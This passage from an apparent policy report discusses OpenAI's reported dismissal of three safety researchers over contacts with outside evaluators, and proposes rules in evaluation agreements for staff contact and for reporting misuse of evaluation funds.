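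Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

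OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", without describing it. OpenAI said it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private.

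Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. thezvi criticizes OpenAI but accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining a dismissal. The dispute isn't about money, since none of the three has said they reported misspent funds.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, but the researchers see that month's agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, thezvi reports.

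The effect on remaining staff may be more lasting. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is one side's account, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI was right. An employee who sees a colleague lose his job over contact with an evaluator, without knowing which message was the problem, may well avoid contacting evaluators altogether.

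In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would help both sides, because a developer has an interest in stopping leaks and could punish them more credibly if everyone knew what counted as a leak.

An evaluation agreement could set such rules before work starts, listing the subjects that staff may discuss freely, the material that needs approval, and a person outside the developer who settles doubtful cases within a day or two. It could also require the developer, if it removes an employee who deals with the evaluator, to give the employee written reasons and tell the evaluator about the removal. The evaluator could then publish that it had lost a contact, without taking a side in the dispute.

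Reports about money need fewer restrictions than reports about models. An engineer can tell a fund's auditor that an evaluator billed for 80 days but turned up for only 50, and this reveals nothing about how the company trains its AI. A fund could require every developer it works with to let staff report suspected misuse of evaluation money directly to the auditor, even if the developer controls all other contact with outsiders.
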